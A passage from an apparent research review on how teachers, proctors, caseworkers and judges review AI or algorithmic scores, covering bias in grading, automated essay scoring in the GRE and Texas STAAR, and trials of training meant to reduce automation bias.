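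The comparison assumes that tests and grades measure the same abilities, but German grades also depend on class participation, where some students may do better than in a written test. Bredtmann and colleagues found that language difficulties with the tests could not fully explain the advantage. They also warn that generous grades may reflect low expectations and mislead students about how well they are doing.

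Another German study reached the opposite conclusion. According to a summary from idw, a German science news service, ninth-graders from minority backgrounds received lower grades than their ability warranted in every subject except biology. Students with a higher body mass index also received lower grades, and students from wealthier families generally received higher ones. If the researchers compared students with equal test scores, errors in the tests could explain some of the disadvantage they found for minority students.

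Bias may matter most when a student is close to a grade boundary. Cassagneau-Francis, Macmillan and colleagues studied teachers who had to grade students and rank them within each grade (*Measuring systematic gaps in teacher judgement*, 2026). This let the researchers compare the lowest-ranked students in one grade with the highest-ranked students in the grade below. Teachers placed female and white students above the boundary more often than expected, and students just above it were significantly more likely to attend university. Another version of the abstract reports bias in favour of female and higher-income students, so the advantage for girls seems a firmer result than the advantage for white students.

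*Systematic divergence between teacher and test-based assessment* (Lee and Newton, 2021), a literature review for Ofqual, describes the regulator's analysis of the grades that teachers submitted when England cancelled its exams in summer 2020. The analysis concluded that these grades did not systematically disadvantage students by protected characteristics, such as ethnicity or sex, or by social background. Even if the grades were fair on average, teachers could still have favoured some students in the closest cases, which an overall comparison could miss.

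These findings suggest that an unbiased AI may not always make marking fairer. In a school where teachers underrate minority students, accurate AI suggestions should raise those students' marks. In a German school where teachers make allowances for minority students, the same suggestions could lower their marks, which some teachers would see as unfair. A school therefore needs to know how its teachers mark without AI before it can tell what the tool has changed.

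### Registered trials with teachers

Researchers have registered several trials that could fill gaps left by the Greek experiment, but they do not appear to have published results yet. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, planned to recruit about 1,500 teachers. For each piece of work, teachers would see no AI mark, an AI mark, or an AI mark with a short explanation. Only some of the AI marks would be wrong, so the trial could measure how often teachers reject correct marks as well as how often they catch wrong ones. The group without AI would also show how much the AI marks shift teachers' own marks.

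The same researchers registered a trial of AI training with 1,200 teachers, *Does AI training increase teacher productivity?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026). Half would start an eight-week course on AI in education immediately and half would wait. In the last three weeks of the course, 300 of the teachers taking it would learn to check AI outputs for errors and bias, while the other 300 would learn about digital tools without AI. All the teachers would mark work with AI suggestions of varying strictness before, during and after the course.

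*Examining Bias in Teacher Evaluations of Students* (Alne, Reiling and Herstad, 2025) describes a registered trial without AI. Teachers mark mathematics and Norwegian assignments for full classes, with randomly assigned names that indicate gender and ethnicity. Marking a full class is closer to a teacher's normal work than marking a single exercise, and it lets the researchers compare how the same teacher marks work under different names.

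The trial *Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026) comes closest to testing whether AI changes teachers' own bias. It was due to involve 3,000 teachers, each marking one real piece of handwritten student work, and to finish on 10 July 2026. The researchers randomly assign the name on the work. A thousand teachers mark without AI, a thousand can use an ordinary chatbot, and a thousand can use an assistant the researchers set up to give either fair or harsh guidance. If the difference in marks between names is smaller among teachers with AI, AI has reduced their bias.

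The trial may be running late, because Monash University's press release about the Greek experiment still described the question of whether AI reduces or amplifies teachers' biases as a future project. The trial may also be too small to detect modest changes. If it uses two kinds of names, about 500 teachers will see each kind without AI and another 500 will see each kind with the ordinary chatbot. By a standard calculation, the trial could then reliably detect a change in the difference between names only if the change were at least about 0.25 standard deviations with the ordinary chatbot, or about 0.3 with the harsh assistant. The whole advantage that Bredtmann and colleagues found for minority students in German was 0.26.

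The harsh assistant is also designed to be harsh regardless of students' names. The trial could show selective adherence, which would mean that teachers accept harsh advice more readily for some students than for others. It would not test whether teachers notice and correct an AI that consistently gives one group lower marks.

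## Evidence from systems in use and from surveys of educators

Participants in the experiments always saw the AI's output, but staff in schools and universities may never open it. The first question is therefore whether anyone reviews it at all.

### Exam-proctoring flags

Exam-proctoring software records students through their webcams and flags behaviour that might be cheating, such as looking away from the screen. ProctorU (2021), an American company that supervises online exams, announced that it would stop selling services in which AI alone watched the exam and the school reviewed the flags afterwards. Its data showed that schools and testing bodies reviewed only about 11% of the sessions that AI had flagged. The company also sold live supervision by trained people, so it had a commercial interest in this finding.

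ProctorU cited a University of Iowa audit as showing much the same, with faculty reviewing just 14% of flagged sessions. Miller (2020), in *Iowa universities plugging holes in massive transition to online*, reports that this figure covers only courses whose instructors had declined a central department's offer to review the alerts for them, as 73% of instructors did in autumn 2019. The department reviewed more than 90% of the alerts in the other courses. If all the instructors had about the same number of alerts, the university reviewed roughly 35% overall.

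Both groups of courses used the same software, so the difference probably comes mainly from whose job it was to review the alerts. Instructors had to fit the reviews around their teaching, and nobody held them accountable for skipping them. The university has since made departmental review the default.

The work is also slow. ProctorU estimates that checking the recordings of a one-hour exam for 150 students can take nine hours. That is less than four minutes per student, so a reviewer would have to skip most of each recording even to finish in that time. Reviewers also have to look at flags that a trained person can quickly dismiss, such as those for a barking dog or a student who keeps rubbing their eyes.

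The software does not decide whether a student cheated, so a flag that nobody opens seldom leads to a penalty. The Iowa auditors were worried about undetected cheating, but for honest students the greater risk is that staff choose which flags to open. Suppose the software wrongly flags ten students in each of two groups, A and B. If a lecturer expects students in group B to cheat, and so opens four flags from group B but only one from group A, group B faces four times as many investigations even though the software treated the groups alike.

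The flags may also be unequal before staff review them. Yoder-Himes and colleagues (2022) found in *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* that one system flagged Black students and students with darker skin for review more often than others. Neither ProctorU nor Miller gives review rates by student group, so it is unclear whether staff made such differences smaller or larger.

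### Accusations based on an AI-writing detector

Flags from AI-writing detectors can do more damage, because a teacher who acts on one accuses a student of cheating. ABC News reported in October 2025 that Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. Staff had been using a detector made by Turnitin, a company that sells plagiarism-checking software. The university called the figures substantially overstated, but said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation. It stopped using the detector in March 2025.

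The university said it immediately dismissed any case where the detector's report was the only evidence. This rule is reasonable, but students still faced investigations. Staff asked some of them for their internet search histories, and one nursing student waited about six months to be cleared. Her transcript was marked "results withheld" while she was applying for jobs. In a record of final decisions, her case would appear as a success for human review because the university corrected the mistake.

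The university dismissed a quarter of the cases, but that share does not measure the detector's error rate. Some referrals had nothing to do with the detector, an investigator may dismiss a case for lack of evidence even if the student cheated, and some students found guilty may have been innocent.

The published figures also do not show which students staff accused most often. Those who speak English as an additional language may be at particular risk. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors wrongly labelled an average of 61% of 91 TOEFL essays as AI-written, but made few such mistakes with essays by American eighth-graders. Turnitin's detector was not among the seven, so the result may not apply to the Australian cases.

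### How large testing programmes divide essays between people and software

Large testing programmes have clearer rules for when a person reads an essay. The GRE, an exam for graduate school applicants, and STAAR, the state tests for Texas schoolchildren, have used very different arrangements.

| | GRE check scoring | Texas STAAR, spring 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who scores every response | One person and the software | The software |
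| What brings in another reader | The two scores differ by more than the 0.5-point threshold | Low confidence, an unusual response or random selection |
| Whose score counts | The first person's, or the average of two people's | A person's if one reads the response, otherwise the software's |

*Evaluation of e-rater for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2012) describes the GRE's threshold for bringing in a second reader. ETS, which runs the exam, also makes its essay-scoring software, e-rater. Suppose a person gives an essay 4 out of 6. The 4 stands if e-rater gives the essay 3.7, but a second person reads it if e-rater gives it 3.2. The final score is then the average of the two people's scores (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014), and e-rater's score never counts towards any essay's final score.

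This arrangement limits the effect of bias in the software but does not remove it. Suppose e-rater gives 3.4 to essays by one group of students that deserve a 4. Human readers correctly give 60% of these essays a 4, but give 20% a 3 and 20% a 5. A 3 is close to the software's score, so it stands. A 5 goes to a second reader, who on average gives a 4, bringing the final score down to 4.5. The software's bias of 0.6 points therefore lowers the group's average by about 0.1 points, from 4 to 3.9, because second readers check the scores that are too high but not those that are too low.

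*Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018) found notable differences between e-rater's scores and human readers' scores for some demographic groups on an older version of the GRE. The differences seem to have had little real effect, as the paper reports that the thresholds prevented them from harming examinees' scores. It was not clear whether e-rater or the human readers were at fault. The readers seemed to follow rules such as "if the essay lacks this, it cannot score above that", while e-rater added up weighted features of the writing.

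Students would have less protection if the software's score counted directly. In *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*, Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) argue for combining human and machine scores. If the two had equal weight, the 0.6-point bias in the example would lower students' scores by 0.3 points instead of 0.1. ETS's *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores* confirms that essays still receive an e-rater score but does not give a threshold or explain how the score affects the result.

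### What Texas found when people scored essays independently

Texas adopted automated scoring after its redesigned tests produced six to seven times as many written answers. The state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024, according to The Texas Tribune (2024). The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) requires human scorers to read at least 25% of the answers in each subject. Scorers must first pass a qualifying test. Humans score all answers to the Spanish-language tests.

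Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* reports that the software scored about 9.7 million answers to reading and writing questions in spring 2024, and people scored 28.2% of them. They scored about 10% of the answers as a random sample, another 16% because the software's confidence was low, and about 2% because the answers were unusual. The cut-off for low confidence was the lowest 10%, but the share rose to 16% because the state updated the software after the tests and sent people the answers that either version had scored with low confidence.

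The human scorers did not see the software's score, so it could not anchor their own. Two scorers read each essay sent for human scoring, and an expert settled the score if theirs differed by more than one point.

The confidence measure found answers that were harder to score. On short answers, the software agreed exactly with human scores 87% of the time in the random sample, but only about 73% when its confidence was low. Two human scorers also agreed less often on the low-confidence answers, 79% compared with 85%. So a person is more likely to improve the score of a low-confidence answer, but is also less likely to get it right.

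Many errors probably remained among the answers that nobody read. In the random sample, the software's score for an essay's ideas differed from the human score by more than one point out of six in 7% to 13% of essays, depending on the grade. Sending the low-confidence essays to people should lower that rate but will not eliminate the errors. A parent who doubts a score can ask the school district to request a human rescore. The district pays a fee unless the score changes, which may discourage some requests.

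The random sample also allows a check for bias. The software scored the essays' ideas slightly higher than people did for every group of students, by 0.02 standard deviations for white students, 0.03 for Black and Latino students and 0.04 for *emergent bilingual* students, who are still learning English. This is good evidence that the software did not, on average, mark these groups more harshly than Texas's human scorers would have.

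However, this comparison leaves out answers that the software marked as unusual or invalid. Some of these received a zero without being read by a person, including essays of eight words or fewer, essays copied mostly from the exam text and answers written mainly in Spanish. About 10% of all essays, and almost 16% of those by third-graders, received such a zero. Many of these zeros were surely correct, since some pupils wrote nothing or refused to answer. But if the rules misjudged some pupils, such as young children who quoted a lot from the text, neither human scoring nor the group comparison would have revealed it.

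The state is also considering no longer having people read answers that contain too many words unknown to the software. Human scorers gave a zero to 97% to 100% of these answers. The change would save work, but the few pupils whose unfamiliar words made sense would lose their only chance of a correction.

### Child-welfare workers and a faulty risk score

The Texas records show how often people and software disagree, but not what reviewers do when they see a wrong suggestion. The best records of that come from outside education. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Call workers decide whether to *screen in* a report, which means sending someone to investigate the family. Since August 2016 they have also seen a score from 1 to 20, which software calculates from public records to predict the risk to the child.

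For a time, a fault caused the software to miscalculate some scores, for example by treating parts of a family's history as zero. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores correctly and compared them with the workers' decisions. It covered 11,802 reports from before and after the software was introduced, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate.

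The software labelled the cases with the highest predicted risk "mandatory screen-in", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to reject one. They screened in 66% of the labelled cases. When the label was wrong, they screened in 57%, so they were somewhat more likely to override a wrong label than a correct one, but they still sent investigators to most of the wrongly labelled families. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway, since a case just below the cut-off is still high-risk.

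The workers seem to have handled scores that were too low better than scores that were too high, and so avoided errors of omission better than errors of commission. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score, compared with about 30% of the rest. Even when the displayed risk was more than 12 points too low, they screened in the most serious cases about as often as when the label was shown. For scores that were too high, the researchers found a clear pattern only in the highest range.

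The workers took some account of the software. Before it arrived, they screened in 58% of the cases that would have qualified for the mandatory label. Afterwards they screened in 71%, while the overall screen-in rate stayed at about 45%. But they do not seem to have known about the fault, so they may not have noticed that some scores were wrong. They may have given the score only moderate weight and relied more on the call and the family's records. This would have protected families from a wrong score whether or not anyone noticed the error.

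The investigations that followed support the workers' judgement. Among the screened-in cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose scores were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. The test is imperfect because investigators can also make mistakes, and nobody visited the families whose cases the workers rejected.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the workers' success. They could still look up the original records, which contained the correct information even when the software had misread it. They had time to do so, and they had learned to make these decisions before the software existed. New staff who have always worked with a score might do worse. The software did not explain its scores, and the researchers are unsure whether explanations would have helped workers spot the fault or discouraged them from opening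 the records.

### Whether the workers reduced racial disparity

The answer depends on what the workers' decisions are compared with. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared them with decisions made before the software arrived and found no significant change in the difference between the screen-in rates for Black and white children. The rate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. Among the highest-risk cases, it rose for both groups, a little more for white children.

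Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared four years of workers' decisions in the same county with the decisions that the score alone would have produced. The screen-in rates for Black and white children would have differed by 20 percentage points under the score alone, but differed by 9 points under the workers' decisions. In interviews, workers said they looked at a family's whole situation and adjusted for factors the software could not account for.

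Both findings can be true because the workers made the disparity smaller than the software alone would have, but not much smaller than it was when they worked without it. Similarly, a university's lecturers could reduce a marking tool's bias but still treat students about as unequally as they did before they had the tool. Whether that is a success depends on whether the university would otherwise let the tool mark alone or not use it.

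A smaller difference in screen-in rates also does not prove that the decisions became fairer. If children in one group are in danger more often, equal rates would leave some of them without help. It would be better to compare how often decisions were wrong in each group, but that would require knowing which children were at risk, including those whose families nobody visited.

### Judges who overrode risk scores

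In Kentucky, human discretion had the opposite effect. Judges there see a score that predicts the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Alex Albright's working paper *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), as summarised by De-Arteaga and colleagues, reports that the gap in incarceration rates between Black and white defendants grew after judges began seeing the scores. Judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black, and judges in counties with more white residents followed the scores more closely.

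The difference between counties can widen the gap between Black and white defendants even if every judge treats both groups alike. Suppose the software recommends release for 100 white and 100 Black defendants. Judges in county X follow this advice 90% of the time and judges in county Y 60% of the time. If 80 of the white defendants and 30 of the Black defendants live in county X, judges will release 84 white defendants and 69 Black defendants. A similar gap could arise at a university if departments with few international students usually accepted the software's advice to drop a misconduct case, while departments with many usually investigated anyway. An audit of individual lecturers would miss this gap because each lecturer could be treating all of their own students alike.

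The two settings differed in ways that may explain the opposite results. Allegheny's call workers all worked for one hotline, so there could be no differences between counties. They could look up detailed records that often showed whether a score made sense, and they needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss the highest scores. Kentucky's judges made their decisions separately across the state, and many of the overrides that widened the gap were stricter than the score suggested. Judges may also fear being blamed if someone they release commits a crime, and that fear can give stereotypes about defendants more influence over their decisions.

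These explanations are possible but untested, since the settings also differed in their laws, people and software. The results also depend on the comparison used. Albright compared decisions before and after the scores were introduced, as did De-Arteaga and colleagues. By that measure, the gap grew in Kentucky and hardly changed in Allegheny. The large reduction in Allegheny appears only in comparison with the software deciding alone.

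Reviewers do not always follow severe advice. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research from Maryland, where people had miscalculated recommended sentences. For violent offences, judges tended to accept recommendations that were too lenient and discount those that were too harsh. The Greek teachers, by contrast, corrected harsh marks less fully when they thought an AI had given them. However, the Maryland mistakes were human, and judges may have had their own reasons to prefer a shorter sentence.

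In schools, at-risk flags are the closest match to the child-welfare score. An adviser is in a similar position to Allegheny's call workers if they can open a student's attendance record and recent work, but not if they see only a red or green symbol. Misconduct panels are more like the Kentucky courts, because many separate decision-makers apply the same rules and each can choose to be stricter than the software.

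### How many teachers use AI to mark

Surveys suggest that marking is one of teachers' less common uses of AI. In *Results from TALIS 2024* (2025), an international survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), about 36% of lower-secondary teachers said they had used AI in their work in the past year. About a quarter of those had used it to assess or mark students' work, or roughly one teacher in eleven overall.

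The share has probably risen since, because teachers' overall use of AI has grown quickly. *Hand in Hand* (2025), a survey report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, found that 85% of US teachers had used AI in the 2024–25 school year, but fewer than half had taken part in any AI training from their school or district. That training may not have covered how to check AI marks, since a course on AI can be entirely about writing prompts or planning lessons.

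The *Anthropic Education Report* (2025) analysed about 74,000 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that appeared to come from university educators. Only about 7% were about assessing students, but in almost half of the grading conversations, the educators handed most of the task over to Claude. The conversations don't show whether the educators then reviewed the marks carefully or copied them straight into the gradebook.

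### What teachers changed in a classroom pilot

*Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on a seven-week pilot of an AI grading platform in Washington state. Nineteen teachers used it in 33 classrooms, where students handed in 936 pieces of work. In the typical classroom, the AI graded 92% of the work. This figure includes all work the AI graded, whether or not the teacher kept the grade, and students could also request AI grading themselves.

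Thirteen of the teachers returned surveys about the results. More than 60% said they could use the AI-written rubrics, most after minor changes, and none reported major changes. About a quarter did not try the rubrics. The teachers were more divided about the feedback, which 57% found clear and useful, 24% called vague or unhelpful and 18% called incorrect or misleading. With so few teachers, one person's answer can move these figures by several points.

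In discussions and interviews, the teachers generally trusted the AI's comments more than its scores. One had set an assessment worth 10 points, but the AI marked some students out of 20. Another said it took off points for things not in the rubric. Several treated the comments as a first draft they could revise. The students checked the results too, and some asked their English teacher why such positive feedback came with such a low score.

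Many of these mistakes were easy to see. A score out of 20 on a 10-point assessment stands out, as did the swapped digits that online workers caught in Beck and colleagues' experiment. The complaints therefore show that the teachers were paying attention, but they don't show how many less obvious mistakes the teachers missed, such as a small bias against one group.

The pilot's purpose may also have affected how the teachers behaved. They attended weekly discussions about the platform and knew that researchers wanted their criticism. Many of the assessments were for practice, so a wrong score did less harm than it would in a final exam. A teacher working alone with grades due the next morning might check less and have nobody to report problems to.

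### What self-reports leave out

Teachers can report whether they opened an AI mark, how long they usually spend on it and what kinds of mistake they remember correcting, but not what share of the AI's errors they catch, because they do not know about the ones they missed. A teacher who says "I check everything" may read every essay and still give marks closer to the AI's than they would have given without seeing them.

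People's opinions of AI also predicted their decisions poorly in the Greek marking experiment and the European hiring and lending experiment. Surveys that find widespread distrust of AI marking are therefore weak evidence that teachers correct it.

Even an accurate count of the marks a teacher changed would not reveal whether the teacher corrects the AI's errors more readily for some groups of students than for others. A teacher who changes 10% of the AI's marks in a class of 30 changes only three, which is too few to show a difference. A school would have to combine the records of many teachers and keep the AI's original suggestion alongside each final mark. It would also need people to mark a random sample of the work without seeing the AI's suggestion or the final mark, as Texas does with about a tenth of its answers.

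## Trials of training and of other ways to reduce over-reliance

A reviewer who rejects every AI suggestion catches all the wrong ones, so counting only missed errors can make general distrust look like skill. An intervention improves a reviewer's judgement if it raises the hit rate (the share of wrong suggestions rejected) without a matching rise in the false alarm rate (the share of correct suggestions rejected). In signal detection terms, d′ rises, rather than the criterion only falling. Most trials in this section took place outside education, and few measured both rates.

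### Letting trainees see the aid fail

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), the Berlin psychologists Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether people check an automated aid more closely after seeing it fail than after only hearing that it can. They trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, the aid raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check its diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but had to click to see each one.

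The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, it also stayed silent during two of the ten faults in training, and the researchers then told these students how many faults they had caught. The 100-minute test followed on the same day.

The first time the aid missed a fault in the test, 80% of the students who had only heard the warning missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid fail. The second time, the figures were 22% and 18%. The warned students seem to have learned from one failure what they had not learned from the warning. A teacher can learn the same lesson from real marking, but a student may get a wrong mark in the process.

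The lesson did not extend to other kinds of failure. At the end of the test, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and about 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment by the same team, the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. Those students checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely while the aid was silent. A test of 45 people a week after similar training also found very strong automation bias among those who had trained with an aid that missed faults and then used one that misdiagnosed faults.

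Seeing an aid give a wrong diagnosis can reduce errors of commission. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey gave 88 students a similar task and again warned all of them. For half, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, 2 of these 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not yet seen it fail. Among students who worked for the full two hours, those who had seen the early failure looked at 97% of the readings needed to check the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92% in the other group. This difference did not fade during the session, though the trust of those who had seen the early failure partly recovered.

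More checking should help people tell right advice from wrong, because the readings in Bahner and colleagues' experiment showed whether a diagnosis was correct. But Bahner and colleagues did not measure how often students rejected correct diagnoses, so their experiment cannot confirm this. Some people also check without taking in what they see. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, five had looked at every reading that contradicted it, and four of those five seem to have done so without paying attention. A school that logs whether teachers opened each essay could likewise count an essay as checked when the teacher had taken nothing in.

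Teaching people about automation bias has had equally narrow effects. In the Skitka team's experiment comparing students working alone with pairs, such training reduced errors of commission but not omission. Sterz and colleagues describe the benefits of training people for oversight as inconsistent. The Berlin experiments suggest that this is partly because people learn to look for the failures they have met. By analogy, a marker who has practised on essays with wrong totals may still miss a bias in how the software judges an argument.

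### Short lessons about how AI works

A written lesson is cheaper than a simulator, but it can make people more suspicious of AI answers without making them better at judging those answers. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 final-year school students in Estonia to read one of two texts. One was a brief introduction to ChatGPT. The other also explained how it works, where it goes wrong and how to use it well, and took about four minutes to read. The students then solved eight mathematics puzzles while seeing ChatGPT's answers, half of which were wrong.

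| | Brief introduction | Full lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Correct answers rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Right choices overall | 62.5% | 57.2% |

Students who read the lesson accepted fewer wrong answers, but this difference could easily be due to chance. They also rejected more correct answers, and that difference was statistically significant. Based on these averages, d′ is about 0.73 for the students who read the introduction and 0.37 for those who read the lesson. With so few students, the drop in d′ is uncertain, but the results give no sign that the lesson improved their judgement.

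Students in the experiment also did little better than chance after rejecting a wrong answer from ChatGPT. Across both groups, they rejected wrong answers 69 times and then chose the right answer 22 times. Guessing among the four remaining options would have produced about 17 right answers. Teachers who correctly distrust a suggested mark can likewise replace it with another wrong one, particularly in a subject they do not know well.

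Other short lessons have had better results. Puppart and Aru cite a five-minute text by Morrill and Noetel (2023) that reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. They also cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin (2021), in which over-reliance fell after people read that the AI did worse on unfamiliar kinds of data. Unlike a general account of AI's flaws, that warning gave people a reason to doubt some outputs more than others.

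*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports on a tutorial designed to show people that AI advice can be wrong. The tutorial made no significant difference overall, but people who had overestimated their own performance relied on the AI more appropriately afterwards, while those who had underestimated themselves relied on it less appropriately. If a department gave all its markers this kind of tutorial, its average results might not change even though some markers improved and others got worse.

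A longer lesson with practice changed more of what pupils did. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French school. Seventy-six had attended a two-hour workshop in which they predicted whether a prompt would work, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt. Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information.

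Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% in the other group. They accepted the complete prompts almost as often as the other group (74.4% against 79.2%). When they used an incomplete prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28%. Their final answers scored 11.4 out of 20 on average, against 10.3.

This is more encouraging than the Estonian result, because the pupils became more cautious mainly about the prompts that warranted it. But the difference in d′ (0.53 against 0.28) was not statistically significant. Clerc and colleagues think the workshop mainly helped pupils act on doubts they already had. That would also help reviewers, such as a teacher who senses that a mark is wrong but approves it anyway.

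The study has several weaknesses as evidence about training. The school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended but missed the test, and the researchers did not follow any pupils after it. They did not collect data on gender or ethnicity, so they could not check whether the workshop worked equally well across those groups.

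Both school trials suggest that participants' self-reports are an unreliable way to judge a course. Estonian students who read the full lesson felt they had learned more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, but they made no better choices. In France, pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI and their own thinking did not reliably predict how they used the chatbot or how well they did.

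*Teachers' trust in AI-powered educational technology and a professional development program to improve it* (Nazaretsky, Ariely and colleagues, 2022) describes a program for serving teachers that aimed to increase their trust in AI tools. More trust is an improvement only if teachers start with too little of it, and their attitudes do not show whether they can tell a good suggestion from a bad one.

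### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

People can still be misled by wrong advice after much longer training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from summer 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% did.

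Half of the physicians received ChatGPT's original recommendations, and the others received a version with deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations. Physicians with the original recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the altered ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

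The trial does not show whether the course helped, because every physician had taken it and the researchers randomised only the errors. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 25. The trial does show that a large problem remained after 20 hours of training, even among professionals who were free to ignore the AI.

In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases using a newer version of ChatGPT. Three of its recommendations again contained errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a green, amber or red rating of each recommendation's accuracy. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95%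 confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Unlike a general warning, the light directs doubt towards particular recommendations. This probably helped the physicians tell right advice from wrong, though the single score does not separate results for the two, and the trial did not test the light without the accuracy figure. The physicians did not necessarily become better reviewers, since they may have relied on three more AI systems to check the first. If so, they would do no better once the light was removed.

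The method can miss biased marking, because the three models are useful only if they do not share the first model's mistakes. If all of them penalise the phrasing of students who speak another language at home, the light will be green for the marks that a reviewer most needs to question.

### Telling people about their own bias

Training about AI does not directly address reviewers' own biases. The best evidence on these biases comes from Italy, where Alesina, Carlana and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing Stereotypes*, studied teachers grading their own pupils. The teachers gave immigrant pupils lower grades than native pupils with similar results on tests marked without names. All the teachers took an Implicit Association Test about immigrants, and the researchers randomly chose whether each would learn their result before or after giving end-of-term grades.

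The gap in grades between native and immigrant pupils was smaller when teachers learned their result before grading. In a second experiment, a general message about bias worked about as well on average, but teachers with stronger negative stereotypes responded only when they learned their own result.

Few trials measure real grades, so this one is unusually relevant to schools. According to an earlier version of the paper, though, the feedback may also have influenced teachers who had not been grading unfairly. Such a teacher might add half a point to every immigrant pupil's grade, which would narrow the average gap without making any individual grade more accurate. The teachers also graded without AI suggestions, so we cannot tell from the trial whether the feedback would help them notice bias in software. In Wilson and colleagues' shortlisting experiment, some participants took an IAT before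 seeing biased AI recommendations, but the evidence that this helped was weak.

Similar feedback has failed to change decisions elsewhere. Yang, Yamashita and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People*, describe a large company that gave employees their results from an Implicit Association Test on gender and a course on managing stereotypes. Employees showed improved attitudes but did not choose more women as mentors or top employees.

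Yang and colleagues explain this with a theory that correcting bias takes four steps. People have to notice the bias, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and then adjust their decisions by the right amount. The company's course helped people notice bias and want to correct it, but gave little guidance on how to adjust their decisions. The Italian teachers had no precise guidance either, but they learned their results shortly before making a specific decision about pupils they knew, which may have made the information easier to use.

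To test more precise guidance, Yang and colleagues asked people to predict strangers' incomes or how likely they were to repay a loan, then selected 99 participants whose decisions were biased. For some, an AI system identified which characteristics had influenced their decisions, compared these with a fairer set of criteria and showed them which decisions to change. The others saw only figures on their own bias, such as the percentages of men and women they had rated as high-risk. Bias fell by a similar amount in both groups.

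That simple feedback would suit schools, which could show teachers their average marks for different groups. But the experiment defined fairness as giving both groups favourable ratings equally often, regardless of their members' actual incomes or repayments. A teacher whose classes differ in achievement could meet this standard only by marking some work wrongly. Feedback meant to narrow the gap between groups would have to show how far the teacher's marks were from the correct ones in each group.

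Training can also make people see bias where there is none. Yang and colleagues cite a video course on detecting sexism in judgements. Afterwards, participants detected more of the sexist judgements but also called more of the acceptable ones sexist, and the course's creators concluded that there was no real improvement. The Estonian trial had the same problem. A misconduct panel with such training might dismiss more of the unfair accusations against international students, but also more of the justified ones.

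Larger studies give little reason to expect lasting changes in behaviour. Lai and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences*, tested nine brief interventions on more than 6,000 university students. All nine reduced implicit racial preferences immediately, but none still had an effect when the students were retested several hours to several days later. Forscher and colleagues (2019), in *A meta-analysis of procedures to change implicit measures*, combined 492 studies and found no good evidence that changing people's scores on implicit measures changes what they do. Most of the studies covered a single short session. The Italian trial is more encouraging because it measured a decision that mattered to pupils, but a school could not assume from it that one disclosure would still affect grades a year later.

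### Rubrics

A clearer marking scheme leaves less room for a teacher's expectations to affect the mark. In *Experimental Evidence on Teachers' Racial Bias in Student Evaluation*, Quinn (2020) asked 1,549 American teachers to assess online a short story by a second-grader. The two versions of the story differed only in the name of the writer's brother, Dashawn or Connor, which was meant to suggest that the writer was Black or white.

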